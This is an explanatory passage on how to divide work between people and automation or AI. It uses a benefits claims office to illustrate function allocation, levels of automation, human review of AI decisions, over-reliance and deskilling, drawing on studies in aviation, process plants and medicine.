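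Researchers at Denmark's Risø laboratory had the same problem in the 1960s, when they found that accidents still happened with extremely reliable equipment. Naikar (2011), in *Cognitive Work Analysis*, describes their study of 29 cases from the nuclear industry and 100 from air transport. Human error played a part in about three quarters of these accidents and occurred when workers faced unfamiliar situations that no designer could have anticipated. In nearly every case, the workers could have coped if they had known the system's actual state.

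This finding led to cognitive work analysis. Designers using this method identify the limits workers must respect, such as the system's purpose and what its equipment can do, instead of prescribing a sequence of steps. Workers can then adapt within those limits. Controlled experiments have shown that displays based on this method can improve performance in many kinds of system. Naikar acknowledges that no such experiments have tested the method's use for designing teams.

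The Risø study covered only accidents. When a procedure works, there is usually no accident to study, so the cases could not show how often strict procedures had kept people safe. The study is a good reason to give workers better information for unforeseen situations, but not to remove procedures for familiar ones.

The psychologist Gudela Grote has argued for flexible rules where uncertainty is high. Such a rule can specify a goal or a way of reaching a decision without specifying the action. In the claims office, "pay tenants who face eviction before their court date" specifies a goal, and "if two documents conflict, consult a colleague before deciding" specifies a way of reaching a decision. A rule that specifies an action, such as "enter the rent shown in the signed letter", is better when the right action is always the same.

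### How tightly to instruct an AI agent

The case for giving people discretion rests on assumptions about them. Caseworkers know what the benefit is for, so they can notice when a rule defeats its purpose. They can learn from the results of their decisions. They also differ from one another, so one may question an interpretation that another takes for granted. Before the office gives similar discretion to an AI agent (software that plans and carries out a series of steps by itself), it should check how far these assumptions hold for the agent.

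Suppose the office tells an agent to close any claim whose documents have not arrived after 14 days, and a claimant's daughter writes that he is in hospital. Most caseworkers would extend the deadline. A capable agent may well do the same, and the office can test this on old claims where following the instruction literally would have defeated its purpose. But these tests cover only situations that somebody has thought of, and discretion is most valuable in situations that nobody anticipated.

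A caseworker whose decision is overturned on appeal can handle the next claim differently. An agent may repeat its mistake unless someone changes its instructions, gives it a record of past results or retrains its model. The correction can reach every copy of the agent at once, which is much faster than retraining 200 caseworkers.

The lack of differences between copies is harder to fix. Suppose an ambiguous rule affects 300 claims a month. If a third of the caseworkers misread it, about 100 decisions will be wrong, but the teams will notice that they disagree. If one agent handles all 300 claims and misreads the rule, it may get all of them wrong, and comparing its decisions won't reveal the mistake.

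Ron and colleagues found this pattern in their AI-written programs, and traced many of the shared failures to particularly difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification. They gave the agents no algorithm or code outline, yet 48 of the 69 programs passed the initial tests, so the agents often managed without instructions about method. All the agents worked from the same specification, so the experiment cannot show how much a clearer one would have helped. Rewording the instructions is also not a good way to get an independent second opinion. In Nogueira and colleagues' tests, the benefit of voting depended much more on the choice of models than on the style of prompt.

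These results suggest that the claims office should define rules more precisely for an agent than for a caseworker, without controlling the order of its work any more tightly. The office could let its agent read documents in any order and decide which missing ones to request. The office should define what counts as proof of rent and require the agent to pass a claim to a caseworker when documents conflict. If the agent must never refuse a claim by itself, the computer system should also prevent it from doing so, because the agent could misread the instruction.

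Herbst's ideal of a unit without outside supervision is therefore a poor starting point for an agent. The office can begin by letting the agent make decisions that are easy to reverse, such as requesting a document, and have caseworkers check a random sample of them. If the agent does well, the office can let it make other types of decisions, adding one type at a time.

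## Dividing tasks between people and machines

An office that hands decisions to its agent one type at a time still needs a way to choose which types to hand over. Engineers use the term *function allocation* for deciding which tasks people do, which machines do and which they share. Researchers have argued about the right rule for it since 1951.

Designers have often divided tasks between people and machines without following any rule. In the early 1980s, Price and Pulliam's *The Allocation of Functions in Man-Machine Systems* described a search through the histories of recent American military projects. Regulations required designers to allocate functions, but the search did not find one project that had done so systematically for the whole system. A report by their company for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission calls the allocation of control functions an "intractable problem" that gets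 worse as systems become more complex. In *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine*, Cummings (2014) still saw little progress more than 60 years after researchers had recognised the problem.

### Deciding by cost or by what machines can do

The simplest rule is to give each task to the person or machine that does it more cheaply. If software can enter the details from rent letters at a tenth of the cost, a benefits office could use the public money it saves to pay for caseworkers to visit people who struggle with the form. Managers, unions and auditors can also all check the costs.

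Grote and colleagues object that this rule neglects whatever is hard to price, such as know-how. A caseworker who types in rent letters learns which landlords leave out the service charge. The budget would include the typing hours saved but not the loss of that knowledge. The objection is more to omitting things from the calculation than to counting costs, and an office could partly answer it by estimating what the extra mistakes would cost.

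Another rule, which researchers call "leftover" allocation, is to automate everything possible and give people the rest. Machines do not get tired, and they can do some tasks that people cannot. Price and Pulliam's examples are working in places too dangerous for anyone to enter and reacting faster than any person can. People following this rule also know what to do as the technology improves, which is to automate more.

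With this approach, nobody designs the job that remains for people. In the claims office, software might take all the straightforward claims and leave caseworkers with illegible letters, angry callers and the question of whether two flatmates are a couple. The British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that this approach leaves people with the hardest parts of the work and too little practice at them. It also treats people only as a source of errors, although somebody has to deal with situations the designers did not foresee.

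### The Fitts list

In 1951 the American psychologist Paul Fitts edited a report on how to divide the work of air traffic control between people and machines. It contains a list of eleven statements about which of them was better at what. De Winter and Dodou (2011), in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, reproduce it, and in slightly shorter words it runs:

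| People were better at | Machines were better at |
|---|---|
| Detecting faint light or sound | Responding quickly, and applying great force smoothly and precisely |
| Perceiving patterns of light or sound | Repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Storing information briefly, then erasing it completely |
| Storing a great deal of information for a long time and recalling the relevant part | Reasoning deductively, including calculation |
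| Reasoning inductively | Doing many different things at once |
| Exercising judgement | |

Taken literally, the list implies that each task should go to whichever performs it better, the person or the machine. This rule appeals to organisations because they mostly automate to improve performance. It is also easy to understand and gives a definite answer. In the claims office, the software would add up incomes and a caseworker would decide about the flatmates.

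In 1963, Jordan accepted that the facts in every version of the list were correct but objected to comparing people with machines. To make the comparison, a designer has to describe a person's work in terms that also fit a machine. Engineers can eventually build a machine to meet any such description, so a person who can be compared to a machine can be replaced by one. Jordan thought people and machines needed each other because people were flexible but inconsistent, while machines were consistent but inflexible.

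De Winter and Dodou reply that the list credits people with abilities, such as improvising, that nobody could describe mechanically. This was a good answer in 1951, but it works only until somebody builds a machine with those abilities. Fitts saw this difficulty, and wrote in 1962 that being unable to build a machine as good as a person at some task "simply indicates our ignorance" of psychology. Machine learning has since given computers a form of inductive reasoning, and AI systems now improvise well enough to write working software from a loose description. The left-hand column looks more like a record of what engineers could not yet build than a description of human nature. The 1951 report allowed for this by comparing people only with "present-day machines".

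Alphonse Chapanis, who co-wrote the report, had become a critic of the list by 1965. De Winter and Dodou cite him among those who argued that advances in machines had made the list outdated and that it left out factors such as economics, social values and the pace of technical change. Other critics pointed out that people and machines may be equally good or equally bad at a task. A caseworker and a program can both check whether a letter is signed, so comparing their abilities does not help the office choose between them.

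Dekker and Woods (2002) made a more fundamental objection in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra* (MABA-MABA stands for "men are better at, machines are better at"). They argued that a machine never replaces a person in a task without changing anything else, because automation changes how people work and forces them to adapt their skills and routines. Suppose caseworkers used to read each letter to find the rent, and sometimes noticed that the landlord was threatening eviction. If software extracts the figure, they no longer read the letter, and they have the new task of checking the software. Testing whether people or software copy rents more accurately would reveal neither change. Herrmann makes the same point about AI, which can create new tasks for people as well as take over old ones. Dekker and Woods therefore wanted designers to ask how people and automation can get along together, instead of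 who does what.

De Winter and Dodou defend the list as a scientific theory. They judge it against six criteria, including simplicity, plausibility and how well it describes actual systems, and conclude that it meets them all. Engineers have generally automated routine tasks and left planning and diagnosis to people, as the list would predict. De Winter and Dodou add that theories of cooperation between people and machines do not tell a designer whether to automate a particular function, and are hard to prove wrong. They also show that the 1951 report anticipated several later criticisms of automation. It warned that pilots who relied on an autopilot might lose some of their skill, and urged "great caution" in assuming that people could monitor a complex machine and take over when it failed.

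De Winter and Dodou defend the list as an explanation of decisions engineers have already made, not as a guide to making them, and most of the critics could accept that. Engineers usually automate routine tasks, but this does not show that they are right to. Woodward's research on firms had the same limit, since it showed only what managers usually did. The complaint about theories of cooperation is fair, though, because a project team eventually has to decide whether software will read the payslips, and asking "how do we get along together?" will not settle it. The team can compare the abilities of people and machines to rule out bad options, then choose among the rest by looking at the work each would create. Fitts ended up close to this view, and called his attempt at a list "trivial and somewhat misleading".

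### Complementary design

*Complementary design* means allocating tasks so that people and machines together achieve what neither can alone. Grote and colleagues base it on differences in kind between the two. People can solve poorly defined problems, while machines solve well-defined problems very efficiently. But people solve poorly defined problems only if they have the necessary skills and the motivation to use them, so the designer has to provide working conditions that support both.

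Designers who only compared abilities would assign the question about the flatmates to a caseworker. In a complementary design, the software would also gather the evidence and find similar past cases, and each caseworker would handle enough of these claims to stay good at them.

Assigning tasks by comparing the abilities of people and machines can create a job that no one can do. When a machine gets a task because people are too slow or inaccurate, the person often gets *supervisory control*, which means monitoring the automated process and stepping in when needed. Grote and colleagues point out that someone who cannot control a process may not be able to supervise it in real time either. For example, a caseworker cannot check a thousand calculations a minute.

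Toshiyuki Inagaki (2018), in *機能配分* ("Function allocation"), adds the criticism that the rules of cost, leftovers and comparison all fix roles permanently. Under *dynamic allocation*, a task can pass between person and machine as circumstances change. The claims software might prepare letters to landlords in a busy week and leave them to caseworkers in a quiet one. Xu (2025), in *Human-Centered Human-AI Interaction (HC-HAII)*, associates fixed allocation with older computers and dynamic allocation with AI, but wants people to keep final authority over decisions.

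Tasks that move between people and software can also get missed. If a caseworker thinks the software has sent a letter to the landlord, but the software's records list the letter as the caseworker's job, nobody sends it. Price and Pulliam had this kind of problem in mind when they called for communication in both directions between people and computers. Operators need to know the state of the system even while a computer controls it, and the computer needs information about what people have done and what they meant to achieve.

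Their own procedure shows how a team might get from the general idea to a decision. It first settles the allocations that leave no choice. *Function allocation myths process and emerging methods* starts in a similar place, by asking whether complete automation is mandatory and whether it is achievable. In Price and Pulliam's version, the team then:

1. assigns to machines whatever regulations, danger or speed rule out for people
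2. assigns to people whatever requires strategy or judgements of value
3. divides the remaining functions by judging which option is best, considering cost and technical feasibility
4. checks whether people can actually do what the plan requires of them
5. checks whether the resulting job is coherent and acceptable to the person who will do it
6. passes the result to the engineers, or goes back to an earlier step

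Earlier methods mostly ended at step 3. Price and Pulliam called their output an untested hypothesis and wanted teams to test it first by reasoning and later with a prototype. In the claims office, step 5 might show that the plan leaves one person pressing "approve" all day.

### Levels of automation

So far, each task has gone to a person or a machine, but many tasks involve both. In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, who were studying the remote control of undersea vehicles, proposed a scale of ten levels between full human control and full automation. Applied to a decision on a claim, the levels are roughly these:

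| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing, so the caseworker does everything |
| 2 | Lists all the possible decisions |
| 3 | Narrows the list to a few |
| 4 | Recommends one |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation if the caseworker approves |
| 6 | Carries it out unless the caseworker objects within a set time |
| 7 | Acts, then informs the caseworker |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the caseworker only if asked |
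| 9 | Acts, and determines for itself whether to inform the caseworker |
| 10 | Acts alone and takes no notice of the caseworker |

The scale helps show differences that are easy to miss. Levels 5 and 6 could use almost the same screen. But if a caseworker is ill for a day, claims at level 5 wait until somebody checks them, while at level 6 the office refuses some claims that nobody has checked.

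In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens pointed out that a system can have different levels of automation at each of four stages of a task: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing a decision and carrying it out. The claims office could automate document collection and payment almost completely and keep the decision at level 4. They proposed judging each combination mainly by its effects on the people involved, such as their workload and awareness of the situation, and then by the machine's reliability and the consequences of its mistakes.

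Even with four stages, such a model describes only a person and a machine working on one task. Two offices could both run at level 5 while one allowed its caseworkers 15 minutes for each claim and the other allowed 30 seconds, so little time that their approval would mean very little. The level also does not depend on whether caseworkers hear the results of appeals or whether a colleague is free to help with a doubtful claim, although both affect the quality of the decisions.

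Jamieson and Skraaning discuss evidence that models based on how individuals process information may describe operators in complex systems poorly. The models' predictions have failed to match what happens in those systems. Jamieson and Skraaning welcome a proposal to account for teamwork and trust as well. A level of automation is useful for specifying what the software will do, but choosing one is only part of designing the work.

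### The KOMPASS method

Researchers at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Zurich developed KOMPASS, a method for complementary design, mainly for automated factories. It gives designers criteria at three levels: the interaction between person and machine, the individual's task, and the whole work system. The criteria below come from Grote and colleagues, along with questions a claims office might ask.

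| Level | Criterion | Question for the claims office |
|---|---|---|
| Person and machine | Process transparency | Can caseworkers see how the software reached its proposal? |
| | Dynamic coupling | Can they choose when and how to work with it, and how closely to attend to it? |
| | Decision authority | Who can start, change or stop a decision? |
| | Flexibility | Can a task pass between caseworker and software? |
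| Individual task | Task completeness | Does the same person prepare, do and check the work? |
| | Planning and decision-making | Does the job require thought? |
| | Communication | Does it require people to talk to each other? |
| | Learning and development | Will someone be better at the work next year? |
| | Variety | Do the claims and activities differ? |
| | Transparency of work flow | Can people see what happens to a claim before and after they handle it? |
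| | Influence over working conditions | Can they change how the work is set up? |
| | Temporal flexibility | Can they decide when to do what? |
| Work system | Task completeness | Does the team handle a claim from arrival to payment? |
| | Independence | Can it keep working when another department is late? |
| | Fit between the need for control and the means of control | Can it correct the problems it has to deal with? |
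| | Polyvalence | Can members do one another's tasks? |
| | Group autonomy | Do members decide together how to work? |
| | Boundary regulation by superiors | Does the manager deal with the team's surroundings and leave its internal work alone? |

The work-system criteria restate much of what Cherns and the Tavistock researchers wanted. The criteria for people and machines are newer, and the least familiar is *dynamic coupling*, which means that a person can tighten or loosen their connection to the machine. *Human-Centred Collaborative System Supporting JIT Delivery in Manufacturing* (Černetič and Blatnik, 2005) lists four aspects of dynamic coupling: time, place, procedure and attention. Software that opens the next claim as soon as a caseworker closes the last one controls the timing of the work. If it also requires a click every minute to stay logged in, it controls the caseworker's attention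 too. With dynamic coupling, the caseworker could, for instance, examine each step of an unusual claim and let the software run through an ordinary one.

Process transparency is difficult with AI, because a caseworker may not be able to follow how a large model works. *Avoiding Black Box Problems by Assigning an Active Role* recommends building complex operations out of small ones that people can understand, such as sorting and comparing, instead of explaining a complicated model afterwards. The office could use separate steps to extract the rent, compare it with the limit and calculate the payment, and display the result of each. A caseworker could then see which step went wrong without understanding how the model reads handwriting.

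A KOMPASS project has four phases. In the first, the team organises the project. In the second, experts analyse the existing work systems using the criteria. In the third, the team examines its own approach to design. A manager may discover, for instance, that the plan is based on the assumption that caseworkers are mainly a source of mistakes, which is the thinking behind leftover allocation. In the fourth, the team derives requirements for the new system.

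Grote and colleagues include the unusual third phase because the criteria contain assumptions about what good work is, and experts who simply announced them could disrupt a democratic discussion and provoke resistance. The method therefore gives people a way to discuss their assumptions and combine what they know. This only partly answers the criticism that sociotechnical designers choose the solution before asking staff to take part, because the criteria still favour autonomy.

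Černetič and Blatnik tried the method on a delivery system at Iskraemeco, a Slovenian maker of electricity meters. The factory ordered about 360 components from 35 outside suppliers and eight internal ones, with about 90 requests a day. For each criterion, the evaluators multiplied a weight from 0 (not important) to 2 (very important) by a score from 1 (bad) to 5 (excellent). They rated the individual tasks very good. They saw the most room for improvement in how people and machines divided the work, and recommended making that division more flexible.

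That result justifies a closer look at the division of work, but it is weak evidence about the jobs. The final scores came from an interview with the people who developed and maintained the software. Somebody who ordered parts with it every day might have scored the individual tasks differently. The researchers also didn't measure whether a more flexible allocation would improve deliveries.

Grote and colleagues also acknowledge that KOMPASS gives designers less help with fitting separate tasks together than with balancing the parts of one task. To fit tasks together, they combine it with de Sitter's sequence for designing flows and control loops.

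### The Sheffield method and the choice of technology

In *A Sociotechnical Method for Designing Work Systems* (2002), Patrick Waterson, Melanie Older Gray and Chris Clegg of the University of Sheffield divide allocation into a sequence of stages. The design team first considers how to organise the work system as a whole, then allocates tasks among people, and only after that decides how people and technology will share the tasks that involve technology. At each stage, future users compare the options against criteria covering the jobs, the organisation and the technology.

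As in de Sitter's sequence, organising the people first changes what the office needs from its software. A team that handles self-employed claimants from application to payment needs software that sets out a year of irregular income so that people can discuss it. If the office had started with the software, it might have bought a product that returns a single decision on each income, and then looked for people to handle the claims the product could not.

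The Sheffield group tried the method at a workshop on redesigning part of a naval command and control system. The early evaluation relied on participants' opinions, so it is evidence of whether they found the method usable, but not of whether a ship would run better.

*Function allocation in complex systems* (2013), which came partly from the same group, argues for making allocation an explicit stage early in the project. It recommends involving both the people who commission and pay for a system and those who will use it, and suggests discussing the options in terms of risk. *Incorporating a 'ladder of trust' into dynamic Allocation of Function* (2024) reviews methods for people working with autonomous machines and similarly concludes that allocation is essentially a matter of exploring the trade-offs between alternatives.

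KOMPASS and the Sheffield method both respond to the complaint that sociotechnical designers accept whatever technology they are given and rearrange the people around it. Grote and colleagues trace this habit partly to early organisation theory, which often treated the technology and the task as the same thing. If the task is defined as running a particular machine, the designer can only decide who runs it. A designer who separates the two can see that the same technology can make very different demands on people depending on how an organisation uses it, and that the task can be a reason to change the technology.

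KOMPASS turns its criteria into technical requirements that an office can write into a contract, such as "Caseworkers must be able to see the original letter beside the extracted figure." In the Sheffield method, the team decides on the technology only after it knows what the technology is for. Černetič and Blatnik describe a third arrangement, in which engineers start from the technology, specialists in work organisation start from the work, and the two groups keep consulting each other until their approaches converge.

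This advice is of little use if the office has already signed its software contract. The office can still change which tasks it uses the software for, set the level of automation where the product allows, and keep its list of requirements for the next contract.

### What people and AI achieve together

Complementary design is meant to produce results that neither people nor machines could achieve alone. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 106 experiments, published between 2020 and 2023, that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combinations did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better by itself.

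Within that average, combinations of people and AI tended to outperform both when the people were better at the task, but tended to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. This is probably because the person has to judge when to overrule the AI, and someone who is less accurate at the task will often be worse at that judgement too. The combinations also did worse on tasks that involved making a decision than on those that involved creating something, such as a text or an image.

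The experiments used AI systems that are now obsolete, so the effect sizes are out of date. The pattern may matter more now, because as models improve, more tasks fall into the group where the AI is better alone. But the results are much stronger evidence against having a person and an AI work on the same question than against complementary design, because nearly all the experiments used the first arrangement. Only three assigned the person and the AI separate parts of a task in advance, which is what function allocation means.

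A machine that performs well alone can fail to help the people who use it. In the 2025 paper *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, Andrew Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems. Language models given the descriptions directly identified a relevant condition in about 95 per cent of cases. People who used the same models for help did so in fewer than 35 per cent of cases, no better than people who used whatever method they normally would. Some left out important details when they described the problem, and some did not follow a correct suggestion. These models, too, are several generations old. Newer ones might ask better questions, but testing a model alone would not show whether it does.

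### Choosing which claims a person should review

The claims office can work out for itself where a person would improve on the software. Suppose a newer version decides 10,000 claims a month and gets 3 per cent of them, or 300, wrong. It also gives each decision a confidence score. It gets 11 per cent of the 2,000 claims with the lowest scores wrong, or 220, and 1 per cent of the other 8,000, or 80.

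If caseworkers review the 2,000 uncertain claims at 15 minutes each, the work takes 500 hours. Suppose 4 per cent of these claims are still wrong afterwards, counting errors the caseworkers miss and any they introduce. That leaves 80 errors in this group and 160 overall. If the caseworkers are tired and 9 per cent are still wrong, 180 errors remain in the group and 260 overall.

Reviewing every claim could add more errors than it removes. The software is already right on 7,920 of the 8,000 claims it classes as high-confidence. If reviewers catch half of the 80 errors and wrongly change 1 per cent of the correct decisions, they remove 40 errors and add about 79.

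| What caseworkers review | Staff time | Errors remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | 300 |
| The 2,000 uncertain claims, with care | 500 hours | 160 |
| The 2,000 uncertain claims, when tired | 500 hours | 260 |
| All 10,000 claims, with care | 2,500 hours | 199 |

Reviewing every claim takes five times as long as reviewing only the uncertain ones, and it leaves more errors because people also review claims that the software judges more accurately than they do. The combinations of people and AI in Vaccaro's experiments did badly for the same reason when the AI alone was better than the person. People help most with the claims they judge more accurately than the software, which may not be the claims that look most important.

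The benefit also depends on how well the software identifies its doubtful decisions. If the office picked 2,000 claims at random, they would contain only about 60 errors. Reviewers who removed the same share of these errors as careful reviewers remove in the uncertain group would prevent 38 errors instead of 140.

Careful review of the uncertain claims takes about 3.6 hours for each error it prevents, and review by tired staff takes 12.5 hours. An appeal takes only 90 minutes of staff time, so review has to be justified by the harm a wrong decision does to the claimant. That harm is also a reason to send some claims to a person even when the software's confidence score is high, such as those where a refusal could lead to eviction.

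The difference between 160 and 260 errors comes entirely from the state of the reviewers, so the office has to decide how to divide the work among people as well as between people and software. Three or four people could review uncertain claims all day, or all 200 caseworkers could each take ten a month. Specialists would get more practice but would be more likely to tire. Sharing the claims would keep everyone familiar with difficult cases, though ten a month may be too few to become good at them. The office could try both arrangements for a month and have experienced staff recheck a sample of claims from each.

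The office should also check a random sample of the claims that nobody reviews, because the 1 per cent error rate could rise after a software update or a change in the benefit rules. Checking 400 of the 8,000 claims would take 100 hours. The sample would contain about 4 errors if the rate were still 1 per cent and about 12 if it had risen to 3 per cent. At the higher rate, the office would need to have people review more claims.

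## Designing the human job that remains

With the same software, careful reviewers in the claims office would leave 160 errors a month and tired ones 260. People review carefully only if they know what the software is doing and are good enough at the work to recognise a mistake. They also need a job they want to keep doing well.

### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, explained how automation tends to produce the opposite of such a job. Her examples come mainly from process plants and aircraft. She describes a designer who thinks operators are unreliable and leaves them only the leftover tasks, usually monitoring the automatic system and taking over when it fails. This approach does not get rid of human error, because designers make mistakes too.

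People are bad at monitoring. Bainbridge cites vigilance experiments from around 1950 showing that, after about half an hour, even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display where little happens. An alarm can replace the person watching, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators write down the readings does not help much, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are.

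Taking over is harder still. Manual skill fades without use. A practised operator brings a process smoothly to a new level with few actions, while one who is out of practice overshoots and then cannot tell whether odd readings come from the fault or from their own correction. Knowledge fades too, because people best remember what they use often. Operators also need to know what the process is doing when they take over. In manually controlled plants, they might arrive a quarter to half an hour before their shift to find out, but someone responding to an alarm does not have that time.

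Operators usually have to take over because something unusual has happened, so they need more skill than on an ordinary day. They have also had less practice. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the greatest investment in training.

The argument is strongest for a process that changes quickly and cannot stop, such as a flight. Bainbridge accepted that if stopping is simple and cheap, the designer can make the system shut itself down. Most benefit claims can wait a day, so a caseworker has time to read the file before correcting a decision. The point about knowledge still applies fully to an office. Bainbridge reported a worry that automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would lack. An office that automates its claims can likewise seem safe for years, until the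 people who used to decide them by hand retire.

### Experiments on over-reliance

Someone who knows how to do a task can still fail to check the machine. In *Automation*, Skitka reports an experiment in which 80 students used a simple flight simulator. They followed a moving target with a joystick while watching gauges and a map for 100 events, each requiring a button press. Some students had a computer aid that announced events and recommended responses. The experimenters told them that the aid could be wrong but the gauges and map were always right.

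The aid gave no prompt for six of the events. Students with the aid missed 2.44 of these on average, while students without it missed 0.18. For another six events, the instruments contradicted the aid's recommendation. Students followed the bad advice 3.92 times on average, and only one student never followed it.

The students underestimated the aid's accuracy, estimating that about 82 per cent of its instructions were correct when 94 per cent were. Telling caseworkers that their software makes mistakes is therefore unlikely to be enough to make them check it. Overall, the aid raised the average score from about 84 correct responses to 89. That improvement would be worthwhile if every event mattered equally, but not if the missed events included an engine fire. Professionals might check more than the students, who were earning course credit and had no passengers to worry about.

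Over-reliance depends on what else people have to do. In 1993, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh compared automation of constant reliability with automation whose reliability varied. After about 20 minutes, people with other tasks to do noticed far fewer failures when the reliability was constant. When monitoring was their only task, they detected failures very efficiently in both conditions. A supervisor may therefore miss a fault because there is too little to watch, as in the vigilance experiments, or because other work takes up their attention.

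Recent medical studies show that professionals have similar difficulties with AI. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered 70.8 per cent of questions correctly alone and 82.6 per cent with a language model. They treated its advice very differently when they judged that a source it cited supported the answer:

| Situation | No supporting source | Supporting source |
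|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, model right: physician adopts the advice | 34% | 77% |
| Physician right, model wrong: physician resists the advice | 92% | 35% |

Whether this extra trust helps depends on how often the advice is right. If the model is right in 80 of 100 disagreements where either it or the physician is right, the rates in the first column give about 46 correct final answers and those in the second about 69. If the model is right in only 40, the first column gives 69 and the second 52. The two columns give the same number of correct answers when the model is right in about 57.

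The physicians themselves judged whether a source supported the answer, and some may have said it did because the answer had already persuaded them, so the sources may not have caused the whole difference. Still, an office should not assume that caseworkers will catch errors just because the software cites a document. Other kinds of explanation have limits too. *AI Consilium*, a 2026 paper on medical second opinions, describes a randomised study in which systematically biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect.

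People don't always over-rely on automation, though. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which pathologists examined tissue with and without AI. The model was wrong in 120 of 5,264 AI-assisted readings, but the researchers counted only 12 cases of harm from adopting its mistakes, at most a tenth of its errors. Skitka's students, by contrast, followed about two thirds of the bad advice. The comparison is rough, because the pathologists would have got some of the 120 wrong anyway. But examining the tissue was their main task, and they could compare the AI's answer with what they saw.

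### Sending information to the people who will act on it

Supervisors can make that kind of comparison only if the evidence reaches them in time. Under Cherns's information flow principle, information should go first to where people need it to act. Mumford contrasts this with bureaucratic firms, which collect figures on a work group's efficiency and give them to management. At the Hunsfos mill, the test sheets went to the foreman, although the screener could have used them to correct the pulp.

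The principle does not mean sending everyone everything. Every alarm interrupts someone's work, and when faults are rare, most alarms can be false even if the detector is fairly accurate. Suppose that 100 of the office's 10,000 monthly claims contain a misread figure. A detector catches 90 of them and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the other 9,900, which is 495 claims. Of its 585 alarms, 90 are real, or about 15 per cent.

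At five minutes each, checking every alarm takes 49 hours. Caseworkers will soon learn that about six alarms in seven are false, and may start dismissing some without looking. If they dismiss half at random, they will find only 45 of the misread figures. The designer could instead raise the detector's threshold or use it only on the claims most likely to contain errors, such as those from self-employed people. The results might be:

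| Use of the detector | Alarms | Real alarms | Share that are real | Faults with no alarm | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All claims, original threshold | 585 | 90 | 15% | 10 | 49 hours |
| All claims, higher threshold (catches 80%, wrongly flags 1%) | 179 | 80 | 45% | 20 | 15 hours |
| 2,000 self-employed claims containing 60 of the faults, original threshold | 151 | 54 | 36% | 46 | 13 hours |

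The higher threshold misses ten more faults, but the office will still find more faults with it unless caseworkers check at least 89 per cent of the alarms at the original threshold. A vendor comparing detectors by the share of faults they catch would recommend the original threshold. To choose between the two, the office needs to know what share of alarms its staff actually check.

It can also make each alarm quicker to check. "Possible error" means a caseworker has to search the whole file, but "rent read as £150 a month, letter says £150 a week", shown beside the letter, takes seconds to check. The alarm should go to the caseworker who can correct the claim, while the analyst receives the totals and looks for patterns. If alarms go to a manager first, the payment may go out before the caseworker sees them.

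Some faults raise no alarm because the automation hides them. Bainbridge noted that automatic controls can keep compensating for a developing failure until nobody can control it, and wanted automatic systems to fail obviously. In the office, software might fill in a missing rent with last year's figure, so the claim looks complete and nobody asks whether the tenant has moved. Leaving the field blank would be more useful, even though it would stop the claim.

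### Loss of skill in Polish endoscopy centres

Bainbridge argued that people lose skills they no longer use, but workplaces rarely measure how well experts work without their automation. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) were able to measure this in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. At the end of 2021, four Polish centres introduced AI that marks possible growths on the screen while a doctor examines the bowel. The centres then used the AI on some days but not others, so doctors who had become used to it still did some examinations without it.

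The main measure was the share of examinations in which the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. In the three months before the AI was introduced, doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations, or 28.4 per cent. In the three months after, they found adenomas in 145 of the 648 examinations done without AI, or 22.4 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the fall ran from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and the fall remained significant after adjustment for patients' age and sex.

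The result surprised Marcin Romańczyk, one of the researchers, who, according to Rogelberg (2025), suspected that over-reliance on the AI was part of the cause. Healthcare in Europe (2025) quotes a commentary that calls the study the first real-world clinical evidence of deskilling. The figures are consistent with deskilling, but also with other explanations.

The study was observational and had no comparison centres without AI, so anything else that changed that winter could have affected the result. For example, Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity to examine people from the waiting list. The number of diagnostic examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. The researchers did not know why more than a third of the patients had come, so they could adjust only partly for differences between them. They also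 had no record of how long doctors spent looking.

Doctors using the AI found an adenoma in 25.3 per cent of examinations, also below the original 28.4 per cent, although the difference was not statistically significant. If doctors had lost only the ability to work without the AI, using it should have made up for the loss. Lower detection in both groups could mean that the new patients had fewer adenomas, or that the doctors had become less attentive whether or not the AI was on.

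The 19 doctors had been out of medical school for almost 28 years on average, and each had done more than 2,000 of these examinations. Budzyń and colleagues argue that the skills of such experienced people were unlikely to change over a few months for unrelated reasons. For the same reason, it is hard to believe that they forgot how to recognise an adenoma in that time. If the AI did cause the fall in detection, it seems more likely that the doctors changed how hard they tried or where they looked, and better working habits might reverse the fall faster than retraining. Budzyń and colleagues conclude only that the AI "might" reduce detection, and call for randomised crossover trials.

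The result, if real, also complicates trials of AI. Once the AI was in use, doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of examinations with it and 22.4 per cent of those without it. A trial that began then would seem to show a benefit, even though doctors had done better before the AI was installed. Employers should therefore measure staff performance before introducing automation, because they cannot recover that baseline later.

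### Ways to keep people in practice

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in every shift, or giving them a simulator if that was impractical. A simple simulator can teach how a process generally behaves, but operators need a realistic one to learn fast and accurate reactions. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has foreseen, so operators also need to practise general strategies for finding out what is wrong.

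The claims office can use its closed claims as an inexpensive simulator. Caseworkers can decide them again and learn the correct answers immediately, without risk to any claimant. But closed claims contain only problems the office has already seen, and caseworkers may find the exercise tedious.

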